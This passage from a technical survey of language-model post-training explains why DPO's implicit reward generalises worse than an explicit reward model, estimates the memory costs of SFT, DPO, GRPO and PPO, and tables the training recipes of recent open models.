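In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation. They compare DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same data with the same loss and network. The explicit model generalises better, especially to responses with unfamiliar wording. The AIHF experiments showed a large gap of this kind.

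The difficulty of generation does not appear to be the cause. If it were, an implicit reward should fail on problems that are easy to check and hard to solve. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested one such problem, finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. After training, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones, even though the model could not produce correct routes.

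One proposed explanation is that the way an implicit reward is calculated ties it to particular tokens. A simplified case shows how this happens. Each answer is one token long, the network's internal state h(x) stays fixed, and training changes only the last layer.

1. As in the analysis of likelihood displacement, the logit of the answer y is w_y·h(x), where the vector w_y belongs to y alone.

2. The gap between the implicit rewards of y and y' is β(w_y − w_y')·h(x), minus its value before training.

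3. A comparison in which "sure" beats "no" changes the vectors of those two tokens and no others.

4. For "certainly" and "never", which don't appear in the data, the gap therefore stays at zero however long training continues. The implicit reward is no better than a coin toss.

An explicit reward model instead calculates u·h(x,y), where the internal state h(x,y) depends on both the prompt and the answer, and the vector u is the same for all answers. If "sure" and "certainly" produce similar internal states, training on a comparison that raises the reward of one also raises the reward of the other.

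Real training also changes the internal states, and longer answers share many tokens, so implicit rewards generalise to some extent. The argument explains why they depend more on wording. It is also compatible with the view of Swamy and colleagues. The route-finding experiment shows that a policy doesn't have to generate well to judge well, and the experiments on summaries show that online training helps most where judging is easier than generating. An explicit reward model could be easier to learn for both reasons. In both accounts, RLHF's advantage comes from how networks generalise, which the equivalence theorem doesn't cover.

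### What the methods cost

A network in training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter with the usual optimiser, for its weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A frozen network needs about 2. If every network has 7 billion parameters, this gives the following estimates, without the memory for intermediate results and for generating text:

| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory | New responses during training |
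|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | policy | none | 112 GB | no |
| DPO | policy | reference | 126 GB | no |
| GRPO with a checker and no KL penalty | policy | none | 112 GB | yes |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reference, reward model | 140 GB | yes |
| PPO | policy, value model | reference, reward model | 252 GB | yes |

By this count, GRPO with a checker needs no more memory than SFT, and sampling takes the largest share of its compute. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, GRPO ran for 200 steps with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses to each prompt, or about 1.6 million responses of up to 16,384 tokens. SFT processed 60,000 existing solutions, counting repeats. A larger model had to generate those solutions first, but they could then be reused for any number of training runs.

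Tuning is harder to quantify. Reinforcement learning can stall if the model never finds a good answer, and Lin and colleagues' models earned almost no reward until they had been trained with ten steps of SFT. SFT doesn't have this problem, though Chen and colleagues found it sensitive to the learning rate. Offline DPO falls between the two because it takes little enough compute to repeat with many settings, but its loss doesn't show which settings worked best.

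### What open developers use

Published recipes now combine the methods. Those below all begin with some form of SFT and use reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in whether they also use DPO.

| Technical report | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| *Qwen3* (May 2025) | SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, more SFT, general reinforcement learning |
| *Kimi K2* (July 2025) | SFT, then reinforcement learning with checkers and with the model's own judgements |
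| *Olmo 3* (November 2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) | SFT on data from specialised models, then GRPO on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together |
| *Ministral 3* (January 2026) | SFT and online DPO, with GRPO between them for the reasoning models |
| *GLM-5* (February 2026) | SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and general tasks in turn |

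Two of the six recipes use DPO. Olmo 3 uses the original offline form, as a low-compute step between SFT and reinforcement learning. Mistral uses the online form for Ministral 3, with a reward model to label fresh responses. The other four developers handle preferences within reinforcement learning. All six recipes still need preference data, because automatic checkers can't judge qualities such as whether an email to a professor is polite.
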